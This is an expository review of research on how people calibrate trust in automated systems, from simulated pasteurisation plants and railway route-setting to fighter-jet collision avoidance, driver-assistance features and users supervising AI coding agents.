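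Much of this drop is to be expected, because the probabilities of getting each question right multiply. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The lower score is still more useful to somebody who wants to leave a series of small tasks to a model without checking them, but it doesn't show whether that person could have predicted which tasks would go wrong.

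Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions partly because models had trouble with them. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models current in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers agreed that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They do show that errors most people would not expect had become uncommon in the best models by November 2026 but had not disappeared.

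The errors had some pattern, since 73 percent of the wrong answers came from questions about seeing. Whether this helps a user depends on how many of the tasks are of that kind. Suppose a model with the same error pattern does 1,000 tasks, half of which involve pictures, and gets 970 right. About 22 of its 30 errors will be among the 500 picture tasks, so it will still get nearly 96 percent of those right. A user who takes over all the picture tasks will be doing half the work, and must do better than that to gain anything. Knowing which kinds of picture cause the errors would help much more.

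### Errors that change from one try to the next

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which makes some of its errors more like machine B's than machine A's. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally put each question to a model at least 30 times. As in the flour example, they split the model's error into bias, the part that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, and variance (the square of the spread), the part that changed. *Error-incoherence* is their term for the share of the total error that comes from variance. It would be 9/25, or 36 percent, for machine A and 100 percent for machine B.

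The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this result, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were, if anything, less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

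If this still holds for newer models, users will find it hardest to learn what errors a model makes on long tasks, which are also the most tedious to check. But repetition can reduce errors that vary between attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. More simply, a user can ask the same question twice and treat a disagreement as a warning. This helps less once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, because the user can't return to the starting point for a second attempt.

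A user may not be able to foresee an error even if it repeats. A model might give the same wrong answer to one question about tax every time, yet answer twenty similar questions correctly. Hägele and colleagues would count that error as bias. Asking again would not reveal it, and the model's other answers would give the user no reason to suspect this one. This is probably the worst kind of error for a user who can't check answers independently.

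### Measuring the effect in real work

The arithmetic shows how much predictable errors could help, and the missile game shows that they did help in one short task. Neither shows how much they would help in a real job. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

A suitable experiment would use professionals, such as weld inspectors, doing their usual work over several weeks. Researchers would give them old cases whose correct answers are already known, so that planted errors could harm nobody. Two versions of a machine would make the same number of equally serious errors, on welds that the inspectors find equally hard. One version's errors would fall in a class that an inspector can recognise, and the other's would be scattered. Researchers would accurately describe the errors to half of the inspectors using each version and leave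 the other half to discover them. All the inspectors would learn the correct answers as late as they normally do.

The main result should be how many welds the inspector and the machine get right together, and how long they take. Trust ratings would be worth collecting too, but they can rise without any improvement in the work. The researchers should repeat the comparison at several levels of reliability, including the high levels at which firms use such machines. When a machine makes only five errors in 1,000 cases, predicting them brings little benefit unless they have very serious consequences.

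The experiment would need about 1,350 welds with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the pair's accuracy from 90 to 93 percent. It would need more if the inspectors differ much in skill.

Researchers could then make the predictable machine gradually less accurate until the two versions were equally useful, which would show how much lost accuracy predictability can make up for. In the idealised example, suppose the machine gets all 150 thin-plate welds wrong and the other 850 right. If an inspector who is right 80 percent of the time takes over the thin-plate welds, the total rises to 970 out of 1,000. A machine with scattered errors would have to get 970 right by itself to match that. Real inspectors would overlook some thin-plate welds and take over other welds unnecessarily, so predictability would probably make up for less in practice.

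## Does working with a machine teach operators when to trust it?

Operators would have less need to understand a machine if a few months of use brought their trust into line with what it can do. Experiments since the early 1990s show that people adjust their trust in a machine to what they see it do, but they often see too little to learn when it will fail.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known experiments in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first study. Each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond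 accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump was working and dropped sharply after each fault.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that trust recovered gradually after a fault, whose effects spread over several trials. Lee also used a time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from earlier ones, to predict when people would use the automatic controllers. The model explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in that use. This figure doesn't show how much trust explained by itself, though it is sometimes read that way, because the model also included people's confidence in their own manual control and their individual bias for or against automation.

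Self-confidence matters because the operator is choosing between using the machine and doing the job by hand. People who trusted the controller little and themselves a lot tended to take manual control, and those with the opposite attitudes tended to leave the controller on. Lee and See describe a similar result with a car navigation aid. Its errors reduced trust and reliance more when drivers were in a city they knew well. In another experiment, people were more confident in themselves than in a machine that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

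These results come from simulated plants, and not every finding from such plants has held up. Muir and Moray found that trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study with undergraduates (*Revisiting human-machine trust*, 2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This is a reason for some caution about exact patterns, although the repeat did not test Lee and Moray's own experiments.

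### A simple model of trust

A short formula shows how trust can fall quickly and recover slowly:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (observed performance − old trust)

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the operator's trust. This formula is an illustration. Lee and Moray fitted a different equation, which treated the plant's output and its faults separately. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 60, *k* is 0.25, and performance is 100 when the machine works and 0 when it fails.

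| Trial | Observed performance | Change in trust | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +10.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 100 | +7.5 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 100 | +5.6 | 83.1 |
| 4 | 100 | +4.2 | 87.3 |
| 5 (fault) | 0 | −21.8 | 65.5 |
| 6 | 100 | +8.6 | 74.1 |
| 7 | 100 | +6.5 | 80.6 |
| 8 | 100 | +4.8 | 85.4 |
| 9 | 100 | +3.6 | 89.1 |

One fault undoes most of the trust gained over four good trials, and it takes four more good trials for trust to rise above its level before the fault. Each good trial closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the effect of the fault fades exponentially.

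Under this rule, experience calibrates trust on average. If a machine works 90 percent of the time, an operator who sees every result will have an average trust of 90. But with *k* at 0.25, trust will typically be about 11 points away from that average, because each recent result counts for so much. With *k* at 0.05, it will typically be only about 5 points away, but it will adjust more slowly when the machine's reliability changes, taking about 14 uses instead of two or three to close half of the gap between the old level and the new one.

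Yang and colleagues found that people's trust in an automated aid changed more after it failed than after it succeeded. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Each time, participants chose one of two pictures, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was right and then rated their trust.

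When trust is above 50, the simple rule already predicts that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. At a trust of 80, a success adds 5 points and a failure takes away 20. But people may also give failures extra weight. If they weighted failures twice as heavily as successes, their trust in a machine that works 90 percent of the time would average only about 82, however long they used it.

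Trust also depended on the person's own answers. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong too, and a correct one raised it more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. So two operators can come to trust machines with identical records to different degrees.

### What operators don't get to see

The formula assumes that the operator sees how the machine performs every time. If a machine only displays information, such as by highlighting possible targets on a screen, the operator can check its output against the raw data without relying on it. But an operator can see how well an automatic pump controller works only while it is running the pump, so one who distrusts it and switches to manual control learns nothing more about it.

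Small differences in initial trust can therefore become large. Suppose two operators rate their own skill at 60 and use the machine only if they trust it more than that. One starts with a trust of 65 and the other with 55, and the machine never fails. Under the simple rule, the first operator's trust reaches 98 after ten uses, while the second never uses the machine and stays at 55. Lee and See suggest this problem may be one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's plant when the automation became more reliable. They also cite an experiment in which an unreliable start left people with less trust even after the machine had improved.

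Operators can avoid this problem by deliberately trying the machine out, and some of Lee and Moray's participants may have accepted worse results for a while to do so. Designers can also show operators what the machine would have done. In many aircraft, a pilot flying by hand can leave the flight director on and compare its guidance with their own flying to learn something about the autopilot.

Frequent use doesn't teach operators enough about rare failures. Suppose one machine fails once in 1,000 uses and another once in 200. After 100 uses, about 90 percent of the first machine's operators and 61 percent of the second's will have seen no failures. Most operators of either machine will have had the same experience, although the second fails five times as often. Proving a low failure rate takes far more than 100 uses, and operators may not be able to tell from a single failure what kind of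 case caused it.

Operators also look less closely at machines they trust. Muir and Moray found that the more people trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, and in the last of Lee's four experiments people checked untrusted controllers more often. This is sensible, but it means that trust can keep growing while faults pass unnoticed. If a machine works 90 percent of the time and its operator notices only half the failures, it will appear to work 95 percent of the time, and under the simple rule trust will settle at 95 percent.

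### Missed failures

Researchers call operators *complacent* when they monitor automation too little to catch its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system was meant to detect malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

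For some participants, the system detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently and the system's reliability made no difference.

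This counts against the idea that practice produces good judgement. People stopped checking the automation when its performance was steady, even though steady performance should be the easiest kind to learn. They missed the most faults when they had other tasks to do, as a lone pilot with a radio to answer does, and operators usually automate a task so that they can do something else. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so the problem is not limited to beginners.

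Some misses are unavoidable, as Moray pointed out, but people's checking can improve. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, participants took over the task of watching the engines for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. Afterwards they were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures than people who had left the task to it throughout.

### Reliance can change without trust

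*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested whether people notice when a machine gradually gets better or worse. The analysis covered 80 people recruited online, who judged whether pictures of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. Participants gave a first answer, saw an automatic recommendation and could then change their answer.

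Each person did six blocks of 50 trials. For half the participants, the aid's reliability rose in steps of ten points from 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, to 100 percent. For the others, it fell from 100 percent to 50. Holland and colleagues measured reliance by how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own, and asked about trust every ten trials.

Reliance followed reliability, rising in one group and falling in the other, but trust did not differ between the groups or change significantly over time. The result for reliance is modest because neither group's trend was significant by itself, although the two trends differed significantly from each other.

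It is unclear how people adjusted their reliance without adjusting their trust. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to know how well they were doing. But participants may have had a faint clue in how often the aid agreed with them. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a perfect aid on 70 percent of the pictures, but with an aid that answers by coin toss on only 50 percent. People could have responded to more frequent disagreement without forming a new opinion of the machine. Whatever the reason, trust ratings alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

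Feedback also matters with today's AI assistants. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions with language models that argued for an answer. Reliance was high from the first trial, at 83 percent in one experiment, and rose little with repetition. It fell only when people learned the correct answers and saw that the model had been wrong. Someone who can't check an assistant's answers could therefore use it for months and have no reason to revise their first impression.

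### A voice that gives away errors

Feedback may not be enough either. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested the *Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model*, in which trust is confidence in one's ability to predict a machine's errors. According to the model, practice will improve calibration only if operators have information that helps them foresee those errors.

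The analysis covered 93 undergraduates who looked through a simulated submarine periscope at 96 ships. They had to say whether each ship was a warship or a merchant vessel and which way it was heading. An automatic adviser called SAM, which was right half the time, gave its answer aloud, and participants could accept it or enter their own. They learned the correct answer straight away.

One group heard SAM speak in a monotone. A second heard its pitch rise or fall at random. A third heard its pitch fall when it was right and rise on whichever item it got wrong, as a person's might when unsure.

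Carter and colleagues measured calibration with a score called *d′*, which is higher when people accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. A score of zero means people can't tell the two apart.

| SAM's voice | First 16 ships | Last 16 ships | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 1.63 | 2.13 | Negligible |
| Random inflection | 1.59 | 1.70 | Evidence against it |
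| Informative inflection | 3.16 | 3.85 | Strong |

The informative voice clearly helped. The evidence that it also helped people learn faster is weaker, because an overall test did not support a difference in how the groups changed over time. The voice also marked every error, and no real machine reports all of its own mistakes.

The other two groups could have predicted SAM's errors from what they saw. SAM was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog and right half the time in haze. It was also right about two-thirds of near ships and one-third of far ones. These figures imply that in haze it was right about every near ship and wrong about every far one. Participants could therefore have avoided every error by accepting SAM's advice in clear weather and for near ships in haze, and rejecting it otherwise. They had also been warned that SAM performed poorly in haze and fog, especially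 at long range.

The operators showed little sign of learning when to trust the machine, even with 96 ships and immediate feedback. Some may have accepted doubtful advice because they could hardly see the ship themselves. Still, a rule with only two conditions seems to have been hard to learn from experience, though one sentence of instruction could have explained it.

### When the machine changes

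Learning takes even longer if the machine keeps changing. Bansal and colleagues were concerned in 2019 about the disruption updates cause, which is worse for people who learn slowly. Suppose an operator uses a machine ten times a week for one kind of task, and adjusts their trust by the simple rule with *k* at 0.05. If an update changes the machine's reliability at that task, the operator will need about 45 uses, or four and a half weeks, to close 90 percent of the gap between their trust and the new reliability. If updates come every month, the operator's trust will always lag behind.

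A decline in a machine's reliability is more dangerous when the machine has a good history. A programmer who has watched a coding agent edit database scripts correctly 200 times will probably check the next script only briefly. If an update has made the agent worse at these scripts, the programmer is less likely to notice than a new user.

Some field data suggest that users do not rebuild their trust from scratch with each new version. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches, about one in every 1,000, grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that regular users were gradually building trust, though they were probably also attempting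 bigger tasks and the product was improving. If users had checked more closely for a while after each release, the trend might have dipped, but these very long stretches are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Users of AI agents

The same study found that experienced users more often let Claude Code run without approvals and also interrupt it more often. The share of sessions without any approvals rose from about 20 percent among newer users to over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. The study also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

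Anthropic attributes the increase in interruptions to people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so many interruptions look like supervision. But people who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so the change in settings alone would cause some increase. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. So the figures don't show that experienced users are better at telling good actions from bad ones.

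In August 2026 Anthropic reported a later, more direct test of that ability, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with an agent that asked for permission to act. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

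The testers' judgement of the requests got worse as they handled more of them, at least within one session. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual, and the company was using the results to argue for fewer permission requests. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. They may find it easier to form an opinion about a plan, or plans may need correcting more often.

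Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the tenth of reviews done with the least experience to 42.4 percent in the tenth done with the most, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Reviewers may have become less careful, the agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which flaws were not worth raising. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent check of the code.

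Users' accounts lend some support to the first. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. As in Holland's result, which came from a different setting, reliance and trust changed independently of each other.

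Developers seem to want more than a good record before they give a coding agent more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about what they would need. They wanted the agent to be reliable, but they also wanted limits on what it could do, a view of what it was doing and a way to undo its actions. People who think predictable, correctable behaviour is enough ask for similar things.

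Knowing the task may help more than knowing the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five per instruction from a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of experts' sessions reached a success confirmed by the transcript, compared with 4 percent of novices'. Novices gave up on 19 percent of troubled sessions without having written any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

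The comparison controlled for the kind and value of the work. But the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. The study also did not measure whether the code worked once people used it.

### What longer studies would need to measure

Most experiments last an hour or two and measure trust and reliance straight afterwards. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a few longer ones. Riedl and Bogert followed chess players who used feedback from an AI system, and found that whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with it. Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust a system over time even though they knew it was imperfect. But longer studies generally don't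 measure whether people can still judge cases without the machine. An operator who loses that ability will also become worse at noticing the machine's errors, and so at learning from them.

Over several months, researchers could ask operators to forecast, before a sample of uses, how likely the machine was to get each case right. They could then compare these forecasts with the true results, which someone other than the operator would have to establish. An operator who says 90 percent every time may be right on average but has not learned which cases are risky. If the gap between forecasts for easy and hard cases grew over the months, that would be good evidence of learning, which a trust questionnaire could not provide.

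The researchers would also need to test people's unaided skill at intervals, since reliance depends on how that skill compares with the machine's. They should continue the study through at least one update and record how long the forecasts take to recover. They should also keep in touch with people who stop using the machine, because a study of only the remaining users would leave out those whose early distrust kept them from learning more about it.

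## What understanding changes in the work of experienced operators

Most experiments on trust in automation use beginners, who have had little time to learn how the machine works and lose little if they misjudge it. Some British railway signallers have worked for years with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which has controlled parts of the network for several decades. Balfe and colleagues watched them at work, then asked how well they understood ARS and how much they trusted it.

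### Automated Route Setting

To let a train through a junction, someone has to set its route by lining up the points and signals. ARS does this automatically, following the timetable and deciding which train should go first when some are running late. In normal conditions it can handle all the timetabled trains. The signaller checks that each train gets the right route at the right time, and tries to keep delays low.

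ARS doesn't show in advance which route it will set next. If a late freight train and a punctual passenger train are approaching the same junction, the signaller can't see which one ARS will send first until it sets the route. A signaller who expects a bad choice can prevent it by setting the other train's route first or by switching ARS off for that stretch of track. Signallers often do this, but they rarely switch off the whole system except during extreme disruption. To judge when to step in, they have to rely on what they know about ARS.

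### Ninety minutes at a workstation

Balfe and colleagues made 24 observations, three at each of eight workstations in four signalling centres. Each observation ran from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so the signallers at any one workstation dealt with almost the same trains. Every five seconds, an observer noted what the signaller was doing. The 21 signallers, three of whom took part twice, all had at least five years' experience with ARS. They also rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works".

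| Activity | Average share of the time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with no other activity | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers at the same workstation spent their time very differently. Balfe and colleagues therefore compared each signaller with the other two at that workstation, and classed each one's monitoring, intervening and quiet time as low, medium or high. After leaving out repeat observations and two evenings with significant disruption, they had 19 signallers, of whom eight were low interveners and five were high.

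The low interveners agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also found it less unpredictable, trusted it more and were more willing to rely on it. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether ARS performs well. Signallers with a lot of quiet time were more likely to find it easy to understand what ARS does, and to believe it was right when they were unsure.

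The time signallers spent monitoring was not linked to any of their answers. They all kept watch, whatever they thought of ARS, and none left the workstation for as long as three minutes. They tended to sit up and watch closely between interventions, and to sit back when things were quiet. Experienced operators may save their closest attention for when they expect to need it, which total monitoring time would not show.

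### How strong the evidence is

The main comparison covers only 13 people, in groups of eight and five. With groups this small, the chance of detecting a difference reaches 80 percent only if the difference is very large, about 1.8 standard deviations. The lack of a significant difference in competence or monitoring is therefore weak evidence that the groups did not differ.

Balfe and colleagues also tested all 19 statements against each of the three activities. Seven of the 19 tests on intervention were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about one expected by chance. But the answers are related, so if a few signallers who happened to like ARS fell into the same group, many answers would shift together. The strongest result, on understanding how ARS works, has a p-value of about 0.016, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16 times in 1,000.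 The simplest correction for running 19 tests would require a p-value below 0.0026, and none of the results meets it.

The study also relied on signallers' own opinions of how well they understood ARS, and one answer gives a reason to doubt those opinions. The low interveners agreed more strongly that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it gives none. They may have meant that they could predict its actions from the positions of the trains. Or they may have thought well of ARS and rated everything about it favourably, including their own understanding of it.

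If understanding ARS and intervening less are linked, either could lead to the other. A signaller who understands ARS may see less need to step in. But one who steps in less also has more chance to see what ARS does when left alone and learn how it behaves.

Ninety minutes may also be too short to tell who is a high intervener. Balfe and colleagues watched one signaller at the same workstation on two evenings that both reportedly ran smoothly. The signaller intervened far more on one evening than on the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

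### When everyone has the same reliable machine

Laboratory studies have mostly found that trust depends on how reliable and competent the machine is. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real safety-critical systems may be fundamentally different. A simpler explanation is that a factor can explain differences in trust between people only if it varies between them.

Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 100, trust rises by one point for each point of reliability and by half a point for each point of understanding. The same rule would lead to opposite findings in two settings.

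| | Laboratory | Signalling centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 60 or 90, as the researcher chooses | 99 for everyone |
| Understanding | 20 to 30, since all are novices | 40 to 90 |
| Largest difference in trust due to reliability | 30 points | 0 |
| Largest difference in trust due to understanding | 5 points | 25 points |

The laboratory researcher would conclude that reliability matters most, and the railway researcher that understanding does. Both would be right about their own participants.

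Some of the signallers' answers fit this explanation. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, so their answers to that statement could not distinguish high interveners from low ones. They also strongly disagreed that it performs well in disrupted conditions, and most thought it less competent than themselves. But people can form different opinions of the same machine's reliability, and low interveners were more likely to say they could rely on ARS to work as it should, so reliability still had some value as a predictor.

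If this explanation is right, a manager choosing between two systems should still look at how well each performs, because the railway study doesn't show that understanding can replace a good record. Differences in understanding matter more once the system is in place and the manager has to decide how to train its operators.

### Were fewer interventions better?

Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse of the automation, but some of them may have been good decisions. Suppose ARS makes 100 routing decisions in an evening, and ten of them would each cause a five-minute delay. A signaller who steps in for only those ten prevents 50 minutes of delay. Another steps in 30 times, including for those ten, and may prevent the same delay with three times the work. A third steps in only twice, correctly both times, and lets 40 minutes of delay happen. A count of interventions would make the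 third signaller look like the best user of ARS.

The study did not measure how much delay each signaller prevented or caused. The signallers who intervened less may have known exactly when to step in, or they may have tolerated more of ARS's mistakes. A signaller who understands ARS well might also intervene more often, because they can more easily see a bad decision coming. Balfe and colleagues also suggest that signallers with more faith in ARS, who were more willing to leave it unwatched, could become complacent.

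### Pilots and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when it detects that a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who are willing to leave it on.

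Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had shaped their trust in the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. To achieve this, the developers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. This showed how late an automatic pull-up had to come for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground, an interval called the *nuisance budget*.

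The test pilots also trusted Auto-GCAS because they had seen it work reliably. Two arrows on their display moved toward each other as the danger grew, so they could tell when the system was about to act. The manoeuvre was familiar because the system levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, much as pilots learn to do.

The arrows and the familiar manoeuvre let pilots predict what Auto-GCAS will do without knowing how it calculates. This fits the view that predictable, correctable behaviour is enough better than the view that operators must understand the machine. ARS has no equivalent of the arrows, which may be why understanding seemed so important to the signallers. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could also encourage pilots to take greater risks near the ground. Their evidence is the reasons 15 test pilots gave, so it doesn't show how much each factor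 contributed.

*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, presents results from three years of surveys and interviews with operational F-16 pilots.

| | Survey responses | Trust | Knowledge of the system | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | Highly variable, moderate at best | Little, with much confusion | About 10% |
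| Year 2 | 100 | Moderate to high | Growing | About 20% |
| Year 3 | 77 | Very high | Good enough for pilots to find the system understandable | About 34% |

Trust and understanding grew together, but almost everything else that could have increased trust grew too. Pilots heard about others whom the system had saved, and a video of it rescuing a student became famous. Pilots also practised with a related function that let them trigger the recovery themselves. Lyons identifies performance as the main reason for trust in the second year. Survey responses also fell, so some of the change could reflect who chose to answer.

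Understanding may have helped pilots interpret failures. Early errors caused uncertainty, and Lyons notes that technical information about their causes was important. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found that first-year pilots blamed faults on hardware and kept a healthy scepticism about the system. If a broken sensor in one aircraft causes an unwanted pull-up, a pilot who knows this has no reason to distrust the same software in another aircraft. But blaming the hardware can also excuse bad software, so someone has to check what went wrong.

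Signallers and pilots also make different decisions about the two systems. A signaller decides, train by train, whether ARS is about to choose well, and can't tell that from its overall record. A pilot mostly decides in advance whether to leave Auto-GCAS on, and may be unconscious when it acts. The record is much more useful for that decision. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

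Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Their pilots will start with the system's long record to look at but little experience of using it themselves, so studying them could help separate the effect of the record from the effect of experience.

### What drivers know about their cars

Signallers and pilots go through formal training, but many drivers work out for themselves what their car can do. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front, and lane keeping assistance steers the car back if it starts to drift out of its lane. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent models that have both systems as standard. About 17 percent wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29 percent wrongly believed that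 it had no lane keeping assistance.

Regular use doesn't necessarily correct mistakes either. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering. Most owners of all four makes thought theirs stayed on. The General Motors and Tesla owners who thought so were wrong about what the machine would do, a mistake that users might be expected to notice sooner than one about how it works.

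A survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American research charity, compared road users with a strong and a weak understanding of driver assistance. Both groups tended to know what adaptive cruise control does, but they differed in their knowledge of its limits. The weaker group was slightly more likely to own the system and had learned about it from the owner's manual, while the stronger group had learned by trial and error. The stronger group was also six years younger on average, so trial and error may not explain the difference.

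Knowing the limits of automated systems may not change what drivers do. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, ran two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off and where they fail. One group also got feedback on practice questions, and another got advice on distraction and overtrust. The second experiment compared training by video with training in a real car. It also compared watching a demonstration with practising. After training, all the participants drove in a simulator through situations that the systems could not handle reliably.

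Every kind of training generally improved people's knowledge. Feedback improved it most in the first experiment, and training in a real car improved it more than video did in the second. But there was no evidence that any training made people significantly better at deciding to switch the systems off when they needed to.

Everyone had some training before driving, so the experiments compared kinds of training and did not test whether training is better than none. The groups were also small, with around 15 or 20 people each. Even so, the groups that learned more did not clearly make better decisions. Drivers who can answer a question about faded lane markings may still notice them too late on the road, or not at all.

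Experiencing the system's limits while driving may work better than learning about them beforehand. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) compared repeated drives with and without situations in which the system reached its limits. Drivers who experienced these situations trusted the system less, monitored it better and took fewer long glances away from the road. Their trust also changed less when the system failed on the fifth drive. The comparison was between two separate studies, so other differences could have contributed to these results.

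### What a training trial would have to vary

A trial with signallers could separate the effects of understanding from the other effects of experience. Researchers would assign signallers to different training at random, because those who choose to learn more about ARS may already like it. They would use a simulator so that everyone faced the same trains.

Half the signallers would learn what ARS does in a range of common situations. The other half would spend the same time on fewer situations and on the rules ARS uses to rank late trains. Within each half, some would use the present screen and others would use one that shows the next route before ARS sets it. If learning the rules reduced delays only on the present screen, a better display could replace teaching them. If it also reduced delays for signallers who could see the next route, especially in situations that nobody had practised,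 the case for teaching operators why the machine acts as it does would be much stronger.

To compare understanding with reliability, the researchers would have to vary both. Each signaller could work with a version of ARS that makes few bad decisions and another that makes many. The sessions should include disruption, when ARS is weakest. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) similarly recommend training in varied scenarios to check whether operators' trust holds up.

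The trial should also test people's understanding instead of asking them to rate it. Researchers could pause the simulator and ask which route ARS will set next, or which it would set if the freight train were ten minutes later. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026) used similar prediction tasks to study people's understanding of a self-driving car. The main outcome measure would be total delay. The researchers could also rerun each session without a particular intervention to see whether it had helped.

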